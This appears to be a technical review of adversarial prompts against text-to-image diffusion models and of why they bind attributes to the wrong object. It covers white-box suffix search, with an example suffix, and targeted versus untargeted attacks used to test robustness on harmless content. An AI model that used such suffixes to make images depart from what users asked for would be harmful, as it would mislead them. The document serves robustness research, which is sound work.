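# Adversarial Prompts Against Text-to-Image Models and the Role of Attribute Binding

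## How a prompt becomes an image, and how the image can depart from it

A text-to-image model is a neural network, or several in a chain, that generates a picture from a written description called the prompt. The prompt's intended content is the set of objects, attributes and relations it describes. An adversarial prompt is one altered or extended so that the picture departs from that content. The change may be a misspelling, a rewording, or a few odd words added at the end. Researchers write such prompts, or use a program to search for them, to test a model's robustness, meaning how well it still produces what users ask for when the wording changes. This kind of robustness concerns harmless content such as objects, colours and counts. Getting forbidden images past a safety filter is a separate problem with its own literature.

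In their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) list two weaknesses in robustness. Models often draw the wrong thing when a prompt contains several objects and attributes, and they also make mistakes when it contains typos or stray characters. The first weakness includes failures of attribute binding. Attribute binding means drawing each attribute on the object the prompt assigns it to. A model that binds attributes well may not also resist altered prompts, and testing whether it does takes some knowledge of how a model turns words into a picture.

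### From words to picture

A user might give the prompt "a red car and a blue bench" to Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. According to Zhang and colleagues, most published attacks run on this model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes its design.

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. All seven words here are common enough to be single tokens, whereas a misspelling such as "bnech" would break into several unfamiliar pieces. The text encoder then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). In Stable Diffusion 1.x the encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP encodes words in context. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) points out that in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat"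 the vector for "cat" picks up information from "blue", and the vector for "bench" should do the same here. The image network gets no other information about the prompt's grammar, so it has no separate record that the blue belongs to the bench and the red to the car.

Stable Diffusion starts from noise and works on a latent, a small grid of numbers. An autoencoder can compress an image into this grid and rebuild an image from it. Rombach and colleagues chose this approach because running the same process on full-size pixels takes far more computing time. A random number generator fills the grid with Gaussian noise. A U-Net, an image network whose layers shrink the grid and then enlarge it, predicts the noise in the grid, and the sampler removes a little of it. This cycle typically repeats 50 times, and then a decoder expands the finished latent into a picture. The U-Net is much larger than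 the text encoder. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives their sizes as about 860 million and 123 million parameters.

At every step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt in its place. A rule known as classifier-free guidance combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\,]$$

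Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt and $\alpha$ is a number greater than 1. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and $\alpha$ amplifies it so that the image follows the prompt more closely. *InitNO* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of starting noise, kept $\alpha$ at 7.5. $\alpha$ also multiplies any change that an altered prompt makes to the prediction.

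The prompt gets into the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each patch of the unfinished image supplies a query vector, each token supplies a key and a value, and the layer computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each patch matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax turns each patch's scores into shares that add up to one. Each patch then receives a mixture of the token values in those proportions. When generation goes well, "car" and "red" receive most of the share from patches on one side of the picture, and "bench" and "blue" receive most of it from patches on the other. Chefer and colleagues average these shares into 16 × 16 maps, one per token, which show roughly where each word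 affects the picture. They drop the marker that CLIP places before the prompt, because it regularly receives much of the attention, and rescale the rest. Self-attention layers in the same network pass information between patches, which helps the car appear as a single object.

The random seed is the number that fixes the starting noise, and it can affect whether the image matches the prompt. Guo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the same prompts, including "A cat and a dog", with different starting noise, and only some starts led to a faithful picture. They classify starting noise as valid or invalid for a given prompt using attention maps from the first denoising step, before any image is visible. *Obtaining Favorable Layouts for Multiple Object Generation* (2024) starts from a similar hypothesis, that the starting noise biases the model towards certain layouts, and adds that the layout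 settles in roughly the first 15 steps. One image is therefore weak evidence about a prompt. If someone types "a red car and a blue bench" once and gets a blue car, the same prompt may still produce a correct image with another seed.

### Later models and current systems

Stable Diffusion 2.x kept the same design, with a CLIP-type encoder and a U-Net. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) made the U-Net three times larger and added a second text encoder. Developers have since moved to diffusion transformers, which cut the latent into patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. One example is FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs (2025), which couples Mistral-3, a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters, with a transformer that generates the image. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, this transformer is an MMDiT, a design in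 which text and image vectors pass through shared attention layers. These layers change the text vectors along with the image vectors, whereas Stable Diffusion's U-Net leaves the text vectors unchanged. The terms token, noise and seed still apply to FLUX.2, but explanations that rely on CLIP or on separate cross-attention maps cannot be assumed to hold for it without new tests.

Commercial systems may also put a language model between the user and the image generator. OpenAI's documentation for the image tool in its Responses API says that the main language model automatically revises the prompt and that the reply includes the new wording in a field named `revised_prompt`. In the documentation's example, the user requests a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear who wears the scarf. The revised prompt says, "The otter is wearing an orange scarf", so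 the language model settled the attribute binding before the image model began. The language model could also correct a typo, and a test would then measure its spelling rather than the image model's robustness. Anyone testing such a system should keep the revised prompt with the image.

OpenAI's *Image generation* guide also describes a more direct route, an Image API in which the developer names the image model and no separate language model is part of the call. Even on this route, the image model may still plan before it draws. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) reported that GPT-Image-2.6 was released in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* lists a `complexity` setting, high by default, for how much that model plans before rendering. Two tests of the same model can therefore differ in route and in planning, and a report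 that omits either is hard to reproduce. The prompting guide's table of request settings also has no seed, so testers cannot fix the starting noise through those settings and have to generate more images.

Some systems generate the picture within a multimodal language model, which handles both text and images. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that its image models before `gpt-image-2` first produced specialised image tokens, but does not say this of the newer ones. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes its image models as built on Gemini, its multimodal model. Jacobs's *Google upgrades Gemini image generation to Nano Banana 2 with 4K support* reports that Nano Banana 2, officially named Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, became the default generator in all of Gemini's image modes. None of these documents describes the models' inner workings in nearly as much detail as is available for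 Stable Diffusion. Most of what researchers know about why a word affects the wrong part of an image comes from the older, open models.

### Four departures from the prompt

Misbinding occurs when a requested attribute appears on the wrong object. If a prompt asks for a red car and a blue bench, for example, the image may show a blue car and a red bench, or make both red. Chefer and colleagues show a case from Stable Diffusion in which the color "yellow" in the prompt was wrongly applied to a bench.

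Neglect leaves a requested object out, as when the red car appears without the bench. In one of Chefer and colleagues' examples, Stable Diffusion was given "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" and drew the bowl but no cat. This can happen because each patch's cross-attention shares add up to one across the tokens, but nothing ensures that any patch gives much attention to a particular object's token. If none does, the object does not appear. Guo and colleagues found that, for a prompt with a rabbit and a crown, "crown" had much weaker attention than "rabbit" as early as the first denoising step, and the finished picture had no crown. *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (2024) addresses neglect in Stable Diffusion versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1.

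Two objects can also blend into one, such as a bench with headlights and wheels. Guo and colleagues show an apple and a pear merged into a single fruit, and they trace this to the objects' self-attention maps, which overlap when they should cover separate parts of the picture. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) got a feather with the outline of a fish from "a silver salmon and a feather". They suspected that the two shared a coarse shape, so they started a run with the salmon alone and switched the prompt to "a photo of a feather" at an early step. This produced nearly the same hybrid. When they switched to a magician instead, nothing like a magician appeared. If similar shapes make blending more likely, a car and a bench, both long and low, would be a riskier pair than a car and a lamp post. Blending can be hard to distinguish from misbinding. *Training-Free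 Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) presents a bear with a beak-like mouth, in a picture that also contains a bird, as a binding error, but a judge could equally well call it blending.

In replacement, an object nobody requested appears in place of one in the prompt, such as a bicycle instead of a bench. Du and colleagues found that "a photo of a bat" produced the animal, but adding "and a ball" produced a baseball bat instead. They then used a method from *What the DAAM* (2022), which traces words to regions of the image through cross-attention, and it linked "bat" to the baseball bat. The model had therefore drawn the word's other meaning rather than ignoring the word.

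One image can show several of these failures at once. If the bench is missing, its blue may well appear on the car, which is both neglect and misbinding. Chefer and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both observe that getting the model to draw an object properly also helps it give that object the right attributes. Testers therefore have reason to record the objects first and the colours separately, since a model that only omits fewer objects will also seem to have improved at colours.

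### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered prompt produces an image that departs from the intended content in any way, such as a blue car, a missing bench or a bench with wheels. A targeted attack succeeds only if the image shows the specific wrong content the attacker chose, such as a red car and a blue *bicycle*.

In *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) try to make Stable Diffusion replace the backpack in "A backpack in a forest" with a cabin. They add an adversarial suffix to the end of the prompt, a run of tokens found by a search program, such as "titanic tycoon cottages caleb dojo". Some of the resulting images showed people in a forest, with neither backpack nor cabin. Such an image is a failure for this targeted attack but would be a success for an untargeted one, so the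 two kinds of attack need separate counts, regardless of how many images must go wrong before an attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" only for attacks that bypass safeguards to obtain forbidden images, which would exclude the cabin attack.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights and being able to compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter a chosen score. Shahgir and colleagues use gradients to pick suffix tokens that move the encoded prompt towards the encoded text about the cabin. Black-box access means only being able to send prompts and receive images. Hosted commercial models usually offer only black-box access, although a visible revised prompt gives the tester a little more information. Prompts found by white-box search on an open model can still matter for a closed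 one because they sometimes transfer, meaning they also work on a model not used in the search. Du and colleagues report such transfer for prompts they found on Stable Diffusion.

### Ordinary failure and failure under attack

Every failure described above can occur without an attacker. Stable Diffusion left out the cat when given the unaltered prompt "A yellow bowl and a blue cat". Such failures are already reflected in the model's base success rate, the share of images that match a prompt when no attack is made, so an attack has to cause additional failures.

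Suppose a model draws the red car and the blue bench correctly for 40 of 100 seeds. A tester misspells "bench", runs the same seeds and counts 60 wrong pictures. The original prompt also produced 60, so the total is no evidence that the typo did any harm. If the model had drawn 95 correctly before the typo, the same 60 failures would be strong evidence that it handles typos badly. Shahgir and colleagues apply this check when choosing their material. Models should be able to draw both the original prompt and the target prompt reliably before any attack begins. If a model can't reliably draw the backpack in the original prompt, an image without one proves little about the suffix, and a failed attack may only mean that the model can't draw the cabin in the target prompt.

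The literature does not always separate adversarial prompts from ordinary prompts that a model renders incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues mention the prompts of *Attend-and-Excite* alongside manually designed adversarial prompts, although requests like "a horse and a dog" contain no alteration. Calling them attacks would settle the relation between binding and robustness by definition, because every binding error would then count as a successful attack.

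An altered prompt can also change the image legitimately, because it now asks for something else. When Du and colleagues replaced "peak" with "peafowl" in a description of a mountain, the peafowl that appeared was correct, but the mountain should not have disappeared. Drawing sports equipment for "a bat and a ball" is less clearly a failure, since an illustrator would very probably do the same.

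## Why models attach attributes to the wrong object

When Stable Diffusion turns "a red car and a blue bench" into a picture of a blue car, researchers have proposed that the mistake may have started in the text encoder, in the attention layers or in what the model learned from its training data. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case in a short review of this literature. When a prompt asks for a striped cat beside a spotted dog, the stripes often end up on the dog or the spots on the cat. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and much of it comes from tasks other than drawing a picture from scratch.

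### Text encoders and the bag of words

One early suspected cause was CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP and three similar models by pairing a picture with two captions made of the same words, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Over 28,748 such cases, CLIP chose the right caption 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A model that fails this test treats a caption as little more than an unordered bag of words. BLIP, another image-text model, scored 88%, so not all such models share the weakness.

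Researchers traced attribute errors to CLIP's training, which rewards the model for matching each picture with its own caption among many others. The other captions usually mention different things, so CLIP can find the right one by recognising the objects, such as a cat and a door, without learning which attribute belongs to which. When the researchers shuffled the words of captions in two standard datasets, most models still matched pictures to captions almost as well as before. They only hypothesised that this weakness carries over from CLIP to image generators. They speculated that Imagen, Google's generator, handled prompts requiring attribute binding better because its text encoder was T5, a language model.

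A low score on this test could come from the caption's vector, the picture's vector or the comparison between them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) distinguished these possibilities in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They froze CLIP and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read one object's colour from the single vector CLIP produces for a whole caption. The test captions paired colours and objects in combinations absent from the probe's training. On scenes of simple coloured shapes, the probe was right every time for captions and 96% of the time for pictures, while guessing would be right 12% of the time. But CLIP scored only 56% when choosing between a correct and a swapped caption for the same kind of scene. Both vectors therefore contained the binding, but CLIP's comparison between them did not use it.

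Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to record only which attributes were present, not which objects they belonged to, and a probe still reached 85% on text. Only the gap between 85% and 100% is therefore evidence that an encoder records which attribute belongs to which object. Stable Diffusion also never compares captions with pictures, and it receives a vector for each token rather than one for the whole caption. Neither study measured what its U-Net can extract from those vectors. Still, it is hard to argue that CLIP simply discards which colour belongs to which object.

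Binding errors persist in models that use T5, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. In *ORCA*, Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026) conclude that T5 preserves the sentence's structure, but in a linguistic form that is misaligned with the visual arrangement, and that training to remove noise does not directly reward the image network for connecting the two. When they added a training signal meant to make this connection, scores rose most on attribute binding, spatial relations and prompts with several objects. This is consistent with their explanation, but their models had at most 458 million parameters and were trained on one modest dataset, so applying the explanation to FLUX.1 is an extrapolation.

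The fix that works best for misplaced attributes seems to depend on the model. In *CCG Diffusion* (2026), changes to attention tended to help Stable Diffusion more, while a written prefix that gives each object's position tended to help Sana more. For colour, the prefix improved Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as it improved Sana. The paper suggests this is because of the models' text encoders. Sana's is Gemma, a large language model. That explanation is plausible, but the two generators also have different image networks.

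### Overlapping attention maps

If "car" and "bench" both receive most of their attention from the same patches of the unfinished picture, those patches take in a mixture of both words, and nothing determines which object belongs there. *A-STAR* (2023) reports this pattern in Stable Diffusion for a bear and a turtle. Averaged over all denoising steps, the attention maps for the two words were strongest in many of the same regions, and *A-STAR* conjectures that this is why only one of the animals appeared.

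*Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) tests the idea by comparing methods that start from the same seed, and therefore from the same attention maps. One method adjusts generation to reduce the overlap, and by the last step the maps of the two objects are largely separate, each concentrated on its own object. In the same comparison, plain Stable Diffusion and *Attend-and-Excite* both left out a plate. This is decent evidence that overlap causes neglect, but weaker evidence about misbinding, where both objects appear and only the colours are wrong.

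In misbinding, the attribute word matters more than the object word. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) examined images with mismatched attributes and found that the attention map for the attribute word (e.g. "red") was noticeably diffuse. But a diffuse map could be a result of misbinding as easily as its cause.

Attention maps can also mislead. In an example from Chefer and colleagues, Stable Diffusion left out a requested frog, but the map for "frog" still highlighted parts of the picture. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a causal study of the tokens that receive the most attention, detected no effect specific to those tokens on how well 553 images matched their prompts (estimated difference +0.0001, 95% confidence interval −0.0039 to 0.0040). A token can receive a large share of attention and still contribute little, because its contribution is that share multiplied by its value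 vector, which can be close to zero.

### End-of-sequence embeddings

CLIP pads every prompt to a fixed length, usually 77 tokens, by repeating an end-of-text marker. "A red car and a blue bench" takes up seven positions and the start marker one, so end markers fill the other 69. Each token's vector can draw only on that token and those before it. The vector for "car" therefore contains no information about "blue", while the vector for "bench" may contain some about "red", and the vectors for the end markers can contain information about the whole prompt. Image patches attend to these markers as they do to words.

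In *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) identify the end markers as the root of attribute leakage, where an edit affects the wrong object. They had a model edit a picture to show "a red diamond and a golden apple". First they encoded each object separately and took the end markers from "a diamond and an apple", which mentions no colours. The attention for "a red diamond" still spread into unrelated regions. They then masked the attention so that each object's words could act only on that object's region. The apple still had diamond-like decoration, and the end markers were the most likely remaining source of the leakage.

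When Mun and colleagues replaced the end markers with zeros, or with the markers from an empty prompt, picture quality and editing accuracy fell badly, so the U-Net evidently relies on what the markers contain. It is less certain how much misbinding they cause when a model starts from noise alone. The published comparisons are mostly individual pictures, and the editing method copies layout information from the source picture, which can itself misdirect attention.

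CLIP reads text from left to right, so in a model that uses only CLIP, words added at the end cannot change the vectors of the words before them. An adversarial suffix can therefore affect the image only through its own vectors and those of the end markers. T5 reads in both directions, so a suffix can also change the vectors of earlier words, such as "car".

Newer systems have similar tokens. Some wrap the user's prompt in a fixed template before encoding it, and *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measures how strongly image patches attend to the template tokens that follow the prompt. As its title indicates, the paper describes these tokens as stores of meaning. Attention measurements alone would not show whether the tokens mix up attributes the way CLIP's end markers do.

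### Captions and learned associations

If a photograph of a red car and a blue bench is captioned "a car by a bench", a model cannot learn from the caption which object a colour word should attach to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* that earlier work relates binding failures to incomplete captions in web-scale training data, but they do not test the link. A direct test would be to train the same generator twice on the same pictures, once with sparse captions and once with full ones.

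More detailed captions were not enough for CLIP-type models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the usual training sets already contained captions with rich structure, which the models could ignore without penalty. A generator, by contrast, has to predict the picture, and putting red on the wrong object makes that prediction worse. Better captions might therefore help generators more than they helped CLIP.

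Training data can also teach a model associations that override an unusual request. In *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion transformer could draw "a child riding a swing" but struggled with "a carrot riding a swing". Without retraining the model, they pushed the prompt's token vectors further apart before the attention layers, and rare content such as a golden retriever with tiger stripes came out more clearly. This suggests that the vectors already contained the unusual request. The change did not work reliably, though. With one prompt and 500 seeds, it shifted the text vectors towards the prompt's meaning about 75% of the time, and in the remaining cases the rare feature was often still missing.

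Polaczek and colleagues report a similar override in a model that generates video with sound. They asked for a talking parrot on a pirate's shoulder and got a talking pirate. They attribute this to a learned link between speech and human figures.

### Misbinding in a diffusion classifier

Learned associations have had a more systematic test, although on classification. A diffusion model can classify an existing picture as follows. The tester adds known noise to the picture's latent and has the model predict that noise under each candidate prompt $c_k$. The prompt with the smallest average error wins:

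$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c_k}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_k)\rVert^2$$

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, July 2026) built a diffusion classifier from Stable Diffusion 2. They compared it with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which matches pictures and captions directly but has the same text encoder, so the encoder cannot explain a difference between the two. Each picture showed two objects, for example a strawberry and a banana, and each prompt named only one, as in "a red strawberry and another object". If the classifier preferred "a yellow strawberry and another object", it had bound the colour of the banana (the distractor) to the strawberry.

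They used 1,500 samples with natural colours and 669 with unnatural ones, such as purple bananas, which they made with the image generator DALL-E 3. Five other kinds of attribute had 600 samples each. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right attribute and the percentage that named the distractor's. Any remaining answers named something else.

| Attribute | Diffusion classifier: right | Diffusion classifier: distractor's | OpenCLIP: right | OpenCLIP: distractor's |
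|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 21.2 | 64.0 | 11.2 | 86.7 |
| Unnatural colour | 61.5 | 33.9 | 61.9 | 36.1 |
| Characteristic part | 11.2 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 60.2 |
| Material or texture | 7.9 | 15.6 | 25.9 | 44.5 |
| Shape | 55.4 | 44.6 | 38.2 | 61.9 |
| Size | 53.3 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 66.2 |
| Temperature | 48.7 | 51.3 | 25.8 | 74.2 |

When fruits had their natural colours, the diffusion classifier chose the distractor's colour three times as often as the right one. It named the colour of a single fruit correctly 77.6% of the time, so poor colour recognition does not explain these errors. The likelier explanation is that "strawberry" already implies red, so "yellow" can describe the banana instead. When the fruits had unnatural colours, their names no longer indicated their colours, and most answers were right.

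Fathi and colleagues measure bias by subtracting the correct rate from the distractor rate, adding one, and halving the result. By this measure the diffusion classifier is less biased than OpenCLIP in every row, scoring 0.714 against 0.878 for natural colours. They also write that it was more often right in every category, but their own figures contradict this for material and, narrowly, for unnatural colour. The material row also shows a weakness in the measure. The diffusion classifier looks nearly unbiased there because it usually named neither object's material. Among the answers that did name one, about 66% gave the distractor's, compared with 63% for OpenCLIP.

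To find out when misbinding sets in, Fathi and colleagues compared the prediction error on the named object with the error on the distractor at each noise level. Timesteps run from 0, a clean picture, to 999, almost pure noise. With natural colours, the error was larger on the distractor from about timestep 600 upwards, with the largest gap near 800. With unnatural colours, it was larger on the named object over the same range. They interpret the natural-colour pattern as misbinding. Another possible explanation is that the model has more trouble predicting whatever the prompt doesn't account for, which is the unnamed eggplant in "an orange carrot and another object" and the oddly coloured carrot in an unnatural picture.

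In the attention maps for the prompt "a purple carrot and another object", attention for the word "carrot" moved to the eggplant. This happened with both natural and unnatural pictures, so the colour word was affecting where attention for the object word went. Phrasing also affected the bias score, which ranged from 60.5 to 82.0 on a 0–100 scale across twelve wordings of the natural-colour prompts.

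Some of this should carry over to generation, because the same network does the denoising. Timesteps above 600 correspond to about the first 20 of 50 evenly spaced steps, when the layout of a picture forms. When Fathi and colleagues ran one scene through the full denoising process with the prompt "a square table and another object", Stable Diffusion 2 gave square forms to a round clock. The distortion disappeared when they removed the word "square".

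The classifier's percentages, such as the 64% in the table, do not estimate how often Stable Diffusion 2 draws a colour on the wrong object. A generator starts from noise rather than a finished picture, and an ordinary prompt names both objects. The classifier also adds up error over the whole picture, so large objects count for more, whatever the prompt says about them. Nor can a single example with a table and a clock provide that estimate. The bias also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, at 63.6 on the 0–100 scale against 71.4 for version 2, but version 3 classified poorly, recognising only 42% of ordinary pictures.

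### Text and image tokens in diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image use the MMDiT design, whose shared attention layers join the text vectors $c$ and the image vectors $x$ into one sequence, $[c; x]$. These layers therefore update each word's vector with information from the image patches and the other words, so the vector for "bench" can change depending on whether a bench is taking shape in the image.

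Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, found a signal of missing objects in FLUX.1-Dev. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and trained probes to predict, from a word's vector during generation, whether its object would be missing from the finished picture. In the early layers the probes did little better than chance, presumably because the word vectors did not yet contain much information from the picture. In the middle layers the best probe was right 91% of the time. Strengthening the signal of a missing object made the object more likely to appear, so the signal influences the picture as well as reflecting it.

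In some models, text matters most in the early layers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor*, blanked out the text in one layer block at a time, using 633 prompts about colour, shape and position. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-Dev, this did the most damage in roughly the first 20 blocks, while Qwen-Image usually recovered unless the block was among the first or last few. The curves for colour, shape and position were similar, so the results show no sign of a separate stage for binding colours.

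The text encoder can also change how the image network finds its information. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small transformers to place two objects as instructed, and all of them learned to do it almost perfectly. With random text vectors, one attention head read the spatial relation and another read the objects' attributes, whereas with T5 the network read both the relation and the object information from a single token. An explanation that holds for one encoder may therefore be wrong for another, even when the pictures look equally good.

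Joint attention has not removed the failures. In Baek and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1-Dev scored 0.81 on prompts with two objects, 0.44 with four and 0.18 with six. If each object independently had a 90% chance of appearing, the score would be 0.81 with two objects and about 0.53 with six. The larger drop suggests that the objects interfere with one another. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell similarly, from 0.82 with two objects to 0.24 with six.

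On a benchmark of attribute binding, the two models scored 0.79 and 0.80 for colour but only 0.50 and 0.58 for shape, with texture in between. Baek and colleagues treat these errors as neglected attributes, and the scores do not show whether a colour is missing or on the wrong object. Both models, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, date from 2024. These results do not cover FLUX.2 or the current commercial generators, where the causes could be different.

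## Choosing test prompts and measuring binding before an attack

FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 get attributes wrong even without an attack, so a tester needs to know how often a prompt fails before altering it. Measuring this requires prompts the model can draw and many images generated from each.

### Prompt pairs

Shahgir and colleagues set three rules for the pairs of original and target sentences in their attacks. The model should draw both sentences reliably, the sentences should differ in exactly one noun, and their pictures should look different. "A person in a park" and "a man in a park" meet the first two rules but break the third. A picture of a man fits both sentences, so it can't show whether an attack worked.

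The first set, HQ-Pairs, contains 100 handwritten pairs of prompts, such as "A swan swimming in a lake" and "A horse swimming in a lake". A program built the second set, COCO-Pairs, from 5,000 captions in MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. It dropped the long captions and used a language model to replace the first noun in each of the rest. Further checks removed a pair if its nouns were synonyms, if one was a kind of the other, or if either couldn't be pictured. The final set uses 500 pairs sampled from the remaining 2,093, each in both directions, for a total of 1,000 ordered pairs.

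Some bad pairs got through, such as "Herd of zebras ..." and "Images of zebras ...", which have different nouns but can describe the same picture. Shahgir and colleagues count an image that fits both sentences as a failed attack, so pairs like this lower the success rate regardless of the suffix.

The first rule also held only in part. With no attack, Stable Diffusion drew the target sentence correctly 82% of the time on average in HQ-Pairs and 69.8% in COCO-Pairs. Shahgir and colleagues treat 90% or more as high, and 42 of the 100 targets in HQ-Pairs fell below that, so even hand-picked sentences need to be measured.

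A test of binding can use pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and describe scenes that look distinct, such as "a red car and a blue bench" and "a red car and a green bench". Red and orange would be a poor choice because judges could disagree about which of the two a picture shows. Objects whose names already imply a colour, such as strawberries, are also risky.

### Base success rate and the number of images

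The base success rate (BSR) of a prompt is

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{images that match the prompt}}{\text{images generated}}$$

Shahgir and colleagues generated 64 images for each sentence. They list this cost among the limitations of their method, and a cheaper way to estimate the rate as future work. The cost is hard to avoid because the starting noise affects whether a picture comes out right. The quantity of interest is the share the model would get right over all possible seeds, and a sample only narrows that share down to a range. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ images matched, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval, with $z = 1.96$:

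$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Images | Matching the prompt | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 38–96% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 23–88% |
| 64 | 64 | 100% | 94–100% |
| 64 | 51 | 80% | 68–88% |
| 64 | 38 | 59% | 47–71% |

Five good images in a row are too few to distinguish a prompt that always works from one that fails two times in five. Five images before an alteration and five after it, on fresh seeds, can still reveal a very large effect. If the alteration did nothing, a difference as large as five matching images against none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and one as large as four against one about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

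Small samples also distort the choice of prompts. A prompt with a true success rate of 70% produces five good images in a row about 17% of the time. A tester who keeps every prompt that gets five out of five will therefore keep some of these, and they will fail about 30% of the time on new seeds even without an attack. It is safer to choose prompts with one set of seeds and measure their base rates with another.

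Averaging over many prompts reduces the number of images needed for each. Shahgir and colleagues generated five images per attack but compared their two search algorithms on 5,000 images each. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates the noise in an overall benchmark score. With one image per prompt, the standard error was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein, a small version of FLUX.2. With four images per prompt, it fell to 0.6 and 1.2. Some published gains are no larger than these errors.

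### One prompt and its swapped twin

The prompt "a red car and a blue bench" can be split into four questions. Is there a car? Is there a bench? Is the car red? Is the bench blue? The table shows the answers for four imagined pictures and whether each picture fits the swapped prompt, "a blue car and a red bench". If an object is missing, the answer to its colour question is counted as no.

| Picture | Car? | Bench? | Car red? | Bench blue? | Questions passed | Whole prompt | Fits the swapped prompt |
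|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue bench | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 | pass | no |
| Blue car, red bench | yes | yes | no | no | 2 of 4 | fail | yes |
| Red car, red bench | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 | fail | no |
| Red car, no bench | yes | no | yes | no | 2 of 4 | fail | no |

The picture with exchanged colours and the one with no bench both pass two questions, although the first shows misbinding and the second shows neglect. To separate them, a tester can count colours only on the objects that appeared. The exchanged picture then scores 0 of 2 and the picture without a bench scores 1 of 1. This count overrates a model that omits objects it would otherwise colour wrongly, so the tester should report it alongside the presence results.

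A cruder checklist would list only a car, a bench, something red and something blue. The image with the colors swapped contains all four, so a judge that checks only whether each object and color in the prompt appears would miss the binding error.

The swapped prompt is also worth running as a prompt of its own. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, use a similar pair, a brown dog with a black cat and a black dog with a brown cat, and point out that a model able to draw both gives its user more control. A model might draw red cars and blue benches well only because such pictures are common in its training data. If it ignores which colour belongs to which object, it draws the same mix of pictures for both prompts. A picture with one car and one bench can't fit both, so the two base success rates, $r$ and $s$, must then obey

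$$r + s \le 1$$

If the success rates on the original and swapped prompts add up to clearly more than 1, that is evidence that the model uses the assignment in the prompt. Suppose the original prompt succeeds on 58 of 64 seeds (91%) and the swapped one on 13 of 64 (20%). The sum is 1.11, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.99 to 1.23, so habit alone could still explain the high rate on the original prompt. If the swapped prompt had succeeded on 50 of 64 seeds, the sum would be 1.69, which habit alone could not explain. A low sum doesn't prove misbinding, because a model that often leaves out the bench also scores badly on both prompts.

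### What the established benchmarks count

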